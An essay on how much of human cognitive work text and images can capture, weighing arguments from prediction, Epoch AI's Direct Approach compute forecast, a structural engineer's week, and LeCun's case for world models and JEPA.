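# How much of human cognition text and images can capture, and what this means for AI automation

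## The claim and its four parts

Cognitive work is paid work that produces information, such as a decision, a design or a document, rather than a physical change made by hand. Accountants, lawyers, programmers and engineers do it, and much of what they receive and pass on is words, numbers, diagrams and pictures. Multimodal AI models now handle the same materials. These models take in or produce more than one modality, which is a kind of signal, such as text, still images, sound, video, touch or movement. If words and pictures are the main inputs and outputs of human thinking, such models could take over a large share of cognitive work.

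By late 2026 the best models read professional material well but are less dependable at making something new from it. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested seven models on drawings from real civil engineering projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95% of the questions about the drawings correctly, but when it had to adapt a sheet to changed dimensions, it got fewer than half of the new values right.

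People hold roughly three positions on how far text and images can take AI. Some think that enough text and images contain nearly everything a machine needs for cognitive work. Others think that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting with a body. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* opens by quoting the computer scientist Terry Winograd on the "tacit embodied understanding that undergirds our intelligence". Still others object that skilled people know a great deal that they have never written down, and perhaps could not.

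Here, text and images capture a piece of cognition if a machine that has only text and images to go on can produce the output a competent person would have produced, or one just as good. The machine need not think the way the person does. This is close to what François Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, calls cognitive automation, which means putting human abstractions into software, either by writing rules or by fitting a curve to many examples, and then using the software for tasks that people normally do. Chollet contrasts this with cognitive autonomy, the ability to handle situations nobody planned for, and thought AI had none when he wrote the essay, around the time of the first driverless taxis. That judgment is now dated, but the distinction is still useful because a record might capture the routine cases of a job and miss the strange ones.

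### Four claims that often travel as one

Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the blogger roon published an essay called "Text is the Universal Interface". In *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, Recto (2025) reads the essay as placing language models in the tradition of Unix, an operating system whose small programs pass text to one another, and objects that it conflates two notions of text, one of which is text as a data format. The larger claim about cognition has the same problem, because it combines four separate claims.

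The *thought claim* is that people think largely in words and mental pictures. The *interface claim* is that the inputs and outputs of cognitive work are largely text and images, however people think while doing it. The *record claim* is that recorded text and images contain enough information for a machine to learn to do the work. The *share claim* is that work with text and images as its inputs and outputs makes up a large share of all paid work.

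These claims can be true independently of each other. A grandmaster playing chess by post receives and sends each move as a few characters on a card, so the interface claim holds completely, whether the grandmaster thinks in words, in pictures of the board or in something else. A carpenter can be the opposite case. He may talk himself through every cut and picture every joint, but the interface claim fails because he has to produce a physical object, such as a staircase.

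The record claim can fail where the interface claim holds. A publisher's editor reads manuscripts and writes letters of acceptance or refusal, so both the input and the output are text. But if the publisher threw away the manuscripts it turned down, and the letters give stock reasons, nobody could learn the editor's taste from the files. In telephone support, the interface claim fails because the caller and the agent exchange speech, but the record claim may still hold, since the manuals and the transcripts of old calls may well teach a machine everything it needs. The share claim could fail even if the other two held for translators, who read and write text and have huge archives of paired documents. Translators are a small part of the workforce, so their case would not show that a large part of the economy works the same way.

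An argument for wide automation needs all three of the interface, record and share claims, but it doesn't need the thought claim. People include the thought claim because, if it were true, writing would be a fairly direct copy of thinking, and training a model on enough writing would also train it on the thinking. If the thought claim is false, the record claim needs other support.

### How a model takes in words and pictures, and how it learns

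A model works on a sequence of tokens, which are small units that software turns into lists of numbers. A program splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each often a word or part of one. It splits code the same way, along with any table supplied as text with marks between the cells. A table on a scanned page is supplied as part of an image.

The image encoder described in *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels on a side and merges each two-by-two block, so that one position in the sequence represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that rate, an A3 engineering drawing at 200 dots per inch would fill about 7,500 positions. Other systems use fewer positions per image. One of the models tested in *CivilCADBench* reduces an image to about 1,024 tokens, so Zheng and colleagues sent it each sheet along with the four quarters of the sheet as separate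 images. Xiaomi handles sound similarly, with an encoder that makes 25 frames from each second of audio, describes every frame with 20 codes, and packs four frames into one position. The same network then processes text, pictures and sound in a single sequence.

To produce pictures and speech, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) adds codes for pieces of images and speech to the model's vocabulary, alongside pieces of words, so that the model can pick any of them as its next token. Separate decoders turn the codes back into pixels or sound. The team calls some loss of detail unavoidable. When they turned a photograph of a bird into codes and back, the eye and the pattern of the feathers changed. The speech codes hold so little information about who is speaking that the decoder needs a separate sample of the voice. When the model interprets an image or sound rather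 than producing one, it also receives a continuous numerical description, which keeps finer detail.

"Text and images" is a loose name for what these systems can take in. Any signal that can be recorded and cut into pieces could in principle be part of the sequence. Text and images matter most because people have already produced so much of both.

Learning starts with prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the sum

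$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one to which it gave probability 1/100 adds about 4.6. The exercise sounds trivial, but the surest way to predict the last line of a worked calculation is to be able to do the calculation. Xiaomi's team trained the larger of their two models on 30 trillion tokens, 27 trillion of them in a stage that used text alone. (The smaller one had a much more even mix, 26 trillion in the text stage and 22 trillion in the mixed one.)

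After training a model on prediction, the developer uses reinforcement learning, which means setting tasks, letting the model try them, and rewarding what works. In each round, Xiaomi's team drew 1,568 tasks and had the model attempt each one 16 times. Automatic tests scored the attempts, and AI graders compared them to separate good solutions from ones that merely passed. Training then made the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. Over this stage, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a similar stage with about 120,000 prompts across images, video, audio and text.

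This second stage changes how much the record claim has to establish. A model that learns from results can find methods that no human wrote down, provided somebody can check the results. But it has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. Xiaomi's team drops any task on which all 16 attempts fail, since equal failures give no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. So for work that is easy to check, the written record only has to get a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, while for work that is hard to check, the record has to supply much more.

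### A structural engineer's week

Structural engineers work out whether a building or bridge will stand up and how large its parts must be. Their work seems to support the interface claim. *Learning to Model in Engineering* (Gainsburg, 2013) points out that most of the buildings do not exist yet, so nearly everything the engineers handle is a model of some kind. *AECV-Bench* (2026) describes two-dimensional drawings as the construction industry's main medium for conveying what a designer intends. *Reading Between the Lines* (Morrow) traces the textbook description of engineering drawing as a "universal language" back to the early twentieth century.

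US government surveys give a rough idea of how structural engineers spend their time, though they group them with all other civil engineers. In the occupational database O*NET OnLine, every respondent used email daily, 90% used the telephone daily, and 76% had daily face-to-face discussions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civil engineers* reports that 85.3% can telework and that they spend an average of 81.5% of the workday sitting.

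| Part of the week | Form | Could it become text or images? | What conversion loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and building codes | Text, tables, diagrams | Already is | Very little |
| Email, reports, cost estimates | Text and numbers | Already is | Very little |
| Drawings | Layered computer files and prints | Already is | A print loses the layers |
| Calculations | Numbers, text, computer models | Already is | Discarded attempts, reasons for trusting an assumption |
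| Calls and meetings | Speech, gesture, sketches | Yes, by recording or transcript | Tone and pointing, in a transcript |
| Tests of soil, concrete or steel | Handling of samples, then a number | The number, yes | The handling |
| Site visits | Sight, sound, touch, walking about | Partly, as photographs, video and notes | Touch, and the choice of where to look next |

Most of the rows are already text or images, but the losses are harder to predict than you might expect from that, and some of the worst are in rows that seem unlikely to lose much.

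Drawings are one example. In the designer's file, each line and label sits on a named layer, such as structural outline or reinforcement, and an engineer can select or edit a whole layer at once. Printing discards the layers. Zheng and colleagues note that somebody could move every reinforcing bar onto the outline layer without changing the printed sheet. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt files from prints, it redrew the lines almost perfectly, but only 62% of the correctly placed points were on the correct layer. This matters in practice because most parties to a construction project hold prints. But it is not an argument against text, because the benchmark's file format is itself text and records the layer of every line.

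Calculations are a harder case because they are wholly digital, yet the finished versions are a poor guide to how the engineer reached the answer. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural engineering request as a chain of interpreted requirements, a computable model, validation records, solver outputs, checks and a final report, and an AI system can at least attempt every link. But for *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers* (2007), Gainsburg watched engineers in two firms and found that what they called "engineering judgment" governed how they used mathematics. In the passages reprinted by the online collection *eng qua eng*, the engineers struggle to put this judgment into words, and they usually write the clean mathematical rationale afterwards. One engineer, Kevin, worked out the answer by approximate methods and then arranged his computer model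 to agree with it, because no building department or reviewer would accept the approximate version.

Kevin's filed calculations consist entirely of text and numbers, but they leave out the step that mattered, so a machine that learned from them would miss it. The interface claim is about as secure here as it ever gets. The record claim has a problem, though it is hard to say how serious. *What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt, 2008) reports on a study of three small Californian firms in which more than 70% of the knowledge engineers used came from practice rather than established theory. But knowledge from practice is sometimes written down, as when a rule of thumb stays in an office spreadsheet for decades.

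The interface claim fails for the site visit, at least on the input side. To find places where the layers inside a concrete slab have separated, an inspector drags chains across it or taps it with a hammer. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Pavements - Sounding* says that intact concrete gives a clear ring and damaged concrete a dull, hollow sound. It also warns that the method is subjective and needs an experienced inspector. Federal bridge rules, in the eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, define a "hands-on inspection" as one within arm's length of the member. The same rules define the inspection report as a document that summarizes the findings, so the product is text even when the work is done on site.

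A microphone can record all of these sounds, and the hollow note, typically between 1 and 3 kilohertz, is well within the range a multimodal model can take in. But inspectors use the chain to find the rough area of damage and then the hammer to trace its edge, choosing each new spot by what they heard at the last one, which someone with only the recording can't do.

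## The case that text and images are enough

Nobody seems to have set out the whole case in one place. One argument, about how people pass work to one another, supports the interface claim. Two others, about prediction and compression, support the record claim by explaining how a machine could learn to do work from what people have written. A forecast also estimates how much computing power this would take.

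### Documents and drawings as the medium of work

In *Text Is the Universal Interface*, roon (2022) proposed adding a language model to the chains of small programs that Unix users build. The model could attempt almost any task that someone can write down. The essay's examples include chess, which models learned because people record games in a standard notation, and a robot that sends the model its possible next moves as text and learns that it should find a sponge before washing the dishes. For any business process, roon suggested asking what goes in, what comes out, and which prompts would turn one into the other. With a smart enough model, this might work for every business problem. If the output had to be a picture, a model such as DALL-E could make one from a description.

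The comparison with Unix is still popular. Rieck adds in *LLMs Are Proof That Unix Won* that the designer of a graphical program has to guess what users will want to do, while small text tools let users decide.

Recto accepts one of the essay's two notions of text, a data format that people can read, search and pass along. It objects to the other, ordinary language, which Unix programs don't use and which is much less exact. It borrows a 1984 complaint by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that tools whose interface is "too fuzzy to be precise in" make their users feel powerful by excusing them from saying exactly what they mean. The objection seems right about Unix, but it does little to weaken the claim that text is a universal interface, because people in offices already work in imprecise English and cope by asking each other what they meant. Recto even grants that text comes close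 to being the universal interface inside organisations, because so much of a firm's knowledge is in its messages, internal wikis and documents.

The blogger thesephist (2022) raised a different objection, that hardly any knowledge work consists of taking in text and producing text. Copywriting does, but most jobs don't, and somebody has to build the model's reasoning into them. That is literally true, but such a job can still consist mostly of text and images when divided into its parts, as the structural engineer's does. The objection is therefore mostly about how much software somebody has to write around the model.

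An older version of the argument, which doesn't involve computers, comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. *Visualization and Cognition* (Latour, 1985) asks why scientists such as Tycho Brahe, Robert Boyle and Louis Pasteur worked on flat sheets of paper instead of on the sky, the air or people's health. Latour called the marks on those sheets inscriptions. Scientists can do things with inscriptions that they can't do with the sky, such as reshuffle them or put them inside a published text, where readers can see what the author is writing about. Latour suggested that this reshuffling may explain most of what we credit to connections in the mind. If so, much of scientific thinking happens on paper, in a form that a multimodal model could take in. But Latour's examples support the interface claim only for work done after the inscriptions exist. Before Brahe had any tables to work on,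 somebody had to point an instrument at the sky and decide what to write down.

The argument includes images as well as text because a complete description in words can still be very hard to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

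One of their examples is a pulley problem. A weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. The second weight also hangs from pulley C. If nothing moves, how much heavier is the second weight?

If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls down on both sides of pulley A with a force of 1, so pulley A pulls on the second rope with a force of 2. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C with a force of 2, for a total of 4. The end of the first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5.

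Most readers will have wanted to draw this, and everyone Larkin and Simon observed did. In a sketch, the next fact you need is usually beside the one you just used, while in a list of sentences you have to search again at each step.

However, a diagram only helps someone who knows how to use it. Larkin and Simon mention physics professors who complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, and suggest that students who lack the rules for reasoning from a diagram would gain little by drawing one. Their conclusion, reprinted in the blog post *problem representation* (2014), adds that the inferences a diagram makes easy may not be the ones the problem requires. In their model, the problem is on paper, while the rules for solving it are in the solver's memory. An office's files could therefore contain every problem the office ever worked on but not the rules for solving them, and a machine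 doing the same work would have to get those rules from another source.

### What prediction rewards

The usual argument is that a model can learn human knowledge and reasoning by learning to predict what people write. What people write depends on what they know, have seen and have worked out, so a model that captures some of this will predict their writing better than one that captures only their style.

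Chess shows how this could work. A model trained on game records can predict the first several moves of many games by copying, since players repeat the same openings. After that the position is often new, and the best way to predict the next move is to work out what a good player would see in it. As the model learns the easy patterns, more of its remaining error comes from moves the player had to think about.

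Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that if a model can write long, new programs that resemble those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they run, it has learned to program, at least for the purposes of someone who wants a program. They sum up the assumption as "indistinguishability implies competence". The reverse does not hold, because a machine can be excellent at the board game Go and play nothing like a human.

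Language models seem to rely on more than surface patterns. In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild imagines a system that has only those patterns. Asked why US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. Language models don't usually talk like this, and they can't be looking up stored answers either, because there isn't enough text in the world to cover everything people ask them.

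So prediction rewards understanding, but the reward can be very small. For example, a doctor's letter of 400 tokens might give the diagnosis in a single token. If a model raises the probability it gives that token from 5% to 50%, its total loss on the letter falls by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). That is less than 0.006 nats per token, and the model might reduce its loss as much by learning how the hospital formats its dates. This is part of why training takes so much text, and why tiny improvements in loss can matter late in training.

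Prediction also rewards a model for copying whatever process produced the text, including its mistakes. A model trained on games between beginners learns to play like a beginner, unless something in the record marks who was playing. Prediction also doesn't reveal what a writer deliberately removed. Kevin, the structural engineer, found his answer by approximation and then made his computer model agree with it, so an AI model trained to predict his files is mostly rewarded for reproducing the computer model. The approximation might show faintly in a choice of assumptions that happens to work out well, and an AI model trained on enough such files might find it. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this when there is a way to check the result, since it rewards the right answer directly, however few tokens the answer takes up.

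### War and Peace against thirty seconds of video

Text has worked better than video for training models, even though video shows causes at work and should be excellent training data if predicting something teaches a model about its causes. Rothschild's explanation is that language is extremely compact. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call takes up about 2.5. The difference is even larger for a single fact. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while 15 seconds of video showing the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief and how he broke the lock, but almost all of that data is wasted if you only need to know whether your bicycle is gone.

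The same comparison works for a whole training set. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, measured about 4.5 characters per token in English. At that rate, the 27 trillion tokens in the text-only stage of Xiaomi's larger model would fill roughly 120 terabytes, or about as much as 46 years of Rothschild's poor-quality video. That much footage could all come from one person's life, whereas the text draws on millions of people.

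Text's compactness makes it easier to predict because there are fewer possible continuations. A text model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a video frame of only 320 by 240 black-or-white pixels could take $2^{76{,}800}$ forms. Rothschild adds that the number of possibilities isn't really what matters, since regularities can make most of them very unlikely.

The more serious problem is that a model trained to predict the pixels of the bicycle video would reduce its loss far more by getting the leaves and brickwork right than by inferring that the man with the bolt cutters doesn't own the bicycle. A written report of the theft already leaves out the leaves. Chess notation also omits irrelevant detail, but it only works for chess. Rothschild thinks language is special because it is both compact and able to describe almost anything. He says it makes general inference "computationally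 tractable", meaning that a computer can do it with a feasible amount of work.

Rothschild's evidence is that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. In the 2024 chapter, he named two results that would prove him wrong. One is a system without any training on language that continues videos well enough to show a good grasp of causes, numbers and what people are trying to do. The other is a language-free system that learns new video and board games about as fast as people do.

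In a note added in May 2026, Rothschild judged that later developments left the argument standing. One was the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These do seem to help his case, since they got better at reasoning by using more language. The other was world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, and his example was Meta's V-JEPA 2. This is harder to wave away. V-JEPA 2 learned from video by predicting missing parts in an abstract code of its own, so it did not have to get every leaf right, and Meta then used it to plan simple movements of a robot arm. That undercuts Rothschild's statement that no network learns intuitive physics just from video. It is still a long way from reasoning about contracts or other people's motives, so the broader premise survives. (He also wrote that no AI system of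 any kind could pick up a new game as fast as a person. That is no longer safe to say of language-trained systems, but their success would not count against him.)

But the premise could be true for reasons other than compactness. Developers have spent enormous sums on training with text, and text contains a vast amount of information about the world that people worked to discover. Rothschild accepts that models learn a language and a great deal of information together, and that the two can't be separated. He also accepts that models get the abstractions in language ready-made. It hardly matters for automation which of these explains the premise, because a machine that learns from text benefits from them all. For the same reason, Rothschild's argument doesn't depend on the thought claim, and he considers it compatible with evidence that people can think without language.

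But a ready-made abstraction is useful only if the people who made it kept the right details. A reader can learn from the word "hollow" that concrete is damaged, but the word leaves out the small differences in sound between taps that an inspector uses to find the edge of the damage. Every abstraction leaves out some detail, and most writers have never had to consider whether a machine would need it.

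### What it would take to imitate a scientist

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI used the prediction argument to make a forecast, which it called the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much computing power it would take to train a model whose scientific papers an expert could not tell from real ones. They assumed that such a model would be at least as competent as the scientists it imitated. Epoch expected cheap automated science to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

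They began by splitting the model's loss into two parts. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because a writer can continue a sentence in more than one way. The rest depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the writer's. With $p$ for the writer's probabilities and $q$ for the model's,

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The left side is the loss. $H(p)$ is the part that no model can remove, and the last term is the *reducible loss*, which shrinks as the model improves.

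Now suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities. If a token is twice as likely to come from the human as from the model, the judge doubles the odds that the author is human, and so on down the page. In logarithms this is addition, and each token of human text adds, on average, exactly the reducible loss. If $L$ is the model's loss per token and $L_\infty$ is the part that nothing can remove, the number of tokens needed to reach odds of $K$ to 1 is about

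$$n \approx \frac{\ln K}{L - L_\infty}.$$

If the reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, then $n$ is 4.6 (the natural log of 100) divided by 0.01, or about 460 tokens, a little under 400 words. Halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs to reach the same odds.

Human judges are slower than the ideal judge because they miss most of the clues. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for this with a *slowdown factor*, the number of times more text a person needs. Nobody had measured it, so Epoch polled its own staff, whose median estimate was about 53, with a wide range on either side. Liu got a much lower figure, between 5 and 14, from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a bot.

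The next step was to connect the loss to computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large they became, so it plays the part of $L_\infty$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.34 and 0.28. For a training run of $C$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), divided as well as possible between a bigger model and more text, Liu works out that

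$$L - L_\infty = \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}.$$

Because the exponent is small, a model needs roughly 100 times as much computing power to double the length of text it can produce that readers can't distinguish from human writing.

Finally, somebody has to decide how long the imitation should last. Epoch started from the length of an average paper, which it put at 5,600 tokens. If a human judge needs that much text to be 90% sure, Liu's version of the law gives these figures for three slowdown factors, the upper two being close to the median and the 85th percentile of Epoch's poll:

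| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss allowed (nats per token) | Training compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | $2 \times 10^{35}$ |
| 53 | 0.021 | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 290 | 0.11 | $6 \times 10^{25}$ |

Liu estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the bottom row is only three times that amount and the top row is ten billion times it. Any single figure from this method is hard to take very seriously because the results depend so heavily on a staff poll.

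Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used ranges for all of these numbers and added projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. It gave transformative AI a 57% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch did not present this as its considered view, and its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for a more cautious 47% chance before 2043. Liu used the same reasoning to reach an almost opposite conclusion, that the first AI to match human scientists would not be a scaled-up GPT. Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a 4,000-word paper, Liu estimated that training would cost about 200 years of world economic output.

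These results conflict less than they seem to, because the method only gives an upper bound. A machine might do good science long before it could pass for a scientist, just as Go programs beat human champions without playing like them. Barnett introduced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* as an upper limit on how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long stretches, not as a description of how developers will train one. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a critic objected that Epoch was using upper bounds as an overall forecast, and Barnett replied that his own estimate centred on about $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

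Nuño Sempere reviewed the paper for Epoch and liked it, but had doubts about several of its assumptions. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, he noted that the scaling law has enough free parameters to raise concerns about overfitting, though he was more concerned about whether the trend would continue. He disliked the slowdown factor because judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and he thought real judges were more likely to misread some of the evidence. He also pointed out that a model might be nearly perfect except for an occasional giveaway, like the badly drawn hands in early AI art, in which case the evidence would arrive in jumps. The derivation treats language as *ergodic*, which roughly means that one long enough sample is typical of the whole, and Sempere wondered whether this holds for texts that announce new discoveries.

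The research group Convergence Analysis found that reasonable-looking changes to the slowdown factor and the required length could move the median date a few decades later. It also reported that when Epoch tried to replicate the Chinchilla law in 2024, it found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used figures from forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the model still implied transformative AI by 2070. Those forecasters had given that less than a 20% chance, so they presumably rejected the method's assumptions and not just its inputs.

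The assumption also has a problem when the product is science. A paper reports measurements that the text before the results section seldom determines. A perfect imitator would therefore fill in plausible results, with the same distribution across many papers as real ones. A judge who had only the text couldn't tell them from real results, but they would often be false. This matters much less for a proof or a computer program, because everything needed to check the work is on the page. For an experiment, somebody still has to take the measurements, as Brahe did for his tables.

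*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the scaling law fits small models well but fails for very large ones, whose loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. The paper proposes that only one component of the loss follows a power law, and that this component makes up most of the loss in small models but a shrinking share in larger ones. If that is right, pure imitation would require even more resources than the table suggests.

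AI has improved quickly anyway. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* still attributed consistently better performance to more computing power, electricity and data, and by then AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. Besides training models to imitate, developers trained them on tasks with checkable answers, which the Direct Approach leaves out. So the upper bound seems to have been far too high to be very useful for mathematics, though it may be more accurate for work that nobody can check easily.

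## The case that intelligence rests on perception and action

The prediction argument assumes that writing captures most of what writers understand. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it captures only a small part, and that people learn the rest by watching the world and acting in it. If he is right, the record claim fails for any work that relies on what people learn this way.

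### Language as a thin summary

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. LeCun and Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, responded with an essay, *AI and the limits of language* (2022), on how such a system could seem both so smart and so limited. They attributed the limits to language itself.

Browning and LeCun argue that language is only one way of representing the world, and that every way leaves something out. Language works well for separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but badly for irregular shapes or the movements you need to surf a wave. Pictures have other limits, such as being unable to express alternatives like "either Picasso or Twombly". Browning and LeCun are rejecting an old idea in philosophy, that knowing something means having the right sentence in mind and seeing how it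 connects to other true sentences. If that were right, an encyclopedia could hold everything there is to know, and a machine that always said the right thing would know what it was talking about.

Browning and LeCun also point out that a sentence conveys little by itself. "The box was in the pen" doesn't specify whether the pen is for writing or for toddlers, so the reader has to decide. Research on reading suggests that a child's understanding of a passage depends mostly on how much the child already knows about the topic. So they think that an understanding without words comes first and makes language useful. In their view, sentences only summarise that understanding, and a model trained on sentences alone doesn't get the understanding itself. They compare the model's knowledge to a mirror, which can reflect almost anything but is only a centimetre thick, and conclude that no amount of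 training on language alone would bring a machine close to human intelligence.

A fair part of this is an argument for adding images to the training data. The essay's examples of knowledge without words include furniture instructions, subway maps and diagrams of neural networks, all of which a multimodal model can take in. Its other examples are the knowledge people get from handling things, or from copying a skilled person's movements as an apprentice. Even these are an objection to the training data rather than to neural networks, which Browning and LeCun say are very good at picking up this kind of pattern.

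Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that a language model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it lost track of a conversation after about a paragraph. LeCun has also changed his list of what these models can't do. In the slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, the list included "reasoning, planning, math". LeCun (2026) began *World Models* by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table.

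The Harvard slides also gave a mathematical reason to distrust long outputs. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the model outside the set of correct answers, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right less than once in 20,000 tries. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. This assumption fails when a model notices its error and goes back, and AI systems have since written long, correct proofs. The 2026 slides do not include the formula.

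In an interview for Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said that language models work for coding and mathematics because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" in those fields. (Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's company.) His explanation of these exceptions seems reasonable, but it is hard to say which other fields it covers. Tax law and bookkeeping are also mostly symbols, as is much of a structural engineer's calculation. If enough office work is like this, someone could accept nearly everything LeCun says about intelligence and still expect language models to automate most office work.

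### Predicting the pen without predicting the pixels

LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He thinks language models don't have one, which is why he told an audience at Brown that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

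The obvious way to get a world model is to cut video into tokens and predict those. LeCun tried something close to this for about ten years and says it failed. One of his examples is a pen that you balance on your hand and then let go. You know it will fall, but you can't know which way. Suppose it is equally likely to fall to the left or the right, and consider one pixel on the left where it might land. That pixel will be dark (1) half the time and light (0) the other half. If a system has to give a single number $q$ for the pixel, and its average error is

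$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2,$$

the best it can do is $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, or grey. The same goes for every other uncertain pixel, so the predicted frame shows two faint pens, one on each side, which is the one thing that will certainly not happen.

A text model doesn't have this problem because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. A video model can't do the same for every possible frame because there are far too many. Modern video generators do produce sharp pictures, but LeCun complains that they do so by inventing plausible details, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That's fine for a film, but someone who wants to catch the pen needs to know what all the likely futures have in common.

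LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the system sees now, $x$, into a list of numbers $s_x$, and turns what it sees later, $y$, into another list, $s_y$. A predictor $P$ then tries to get from the first list to the second. In versions meant for planning, it also receives the action $a$. Training reduces the distance

$$D\big(P(s_x, a),\, s_y\big).$$

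The system never has to rebuild $y$ itself, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the direction the pen falls and the glint on its barrel, and keep the fact that the pen ends up lying down. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika discuss the same idea in science. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, and it works because it ignores where each molecule is.

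JEPA is prone to a failure that researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for everything it sees, the predictor is always right and the distance is zero, but the system has learned nothing. A text model can't fail this way because its targets are real words, which it can't change. One remedy is to penalise the encoder unless its numbers vary from one example to the next and don't duplicate each other. Another is to take the targets from a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. LeCun admits in his Harvard slides that nobody completely understands why the second method works.

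Once a system can predict the results of actions, it can plan by search. It starts from the present state, tries a sequence of actions in its model, and measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} D(s_T, s_{\text{goal}}), \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t).$$

It then changes the actions and tries again. For long plans, LeCun wants several such models stacked in levels. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top model would plan to go to the airport, a lower one to find a taxi, and a still lower one to get down to the street. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below it, but in less detail.

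A language model that writes out its next action does none of this. LeCun accepts that some systems now generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models.

Office work may not need the better kind of world model. A coding system can find out what a program does by running it and reading any error message. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in the 1980s that "the world is its own best model", according to a history of world models in Quanta Magazine. Testing actions directly works well in software, where a failed attempt takes only a few seconds, but it's a terrible way to choose a patient's treatment or run a chemical plant, which are two of the uses LeCun has in mind.

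LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build these systems at a new company, AMI Labs. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI Labs says that real intelligence "does not start in language" and lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care among the intended uses of its technology. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes AMI Labs' partnership with the health-care company Nabla.

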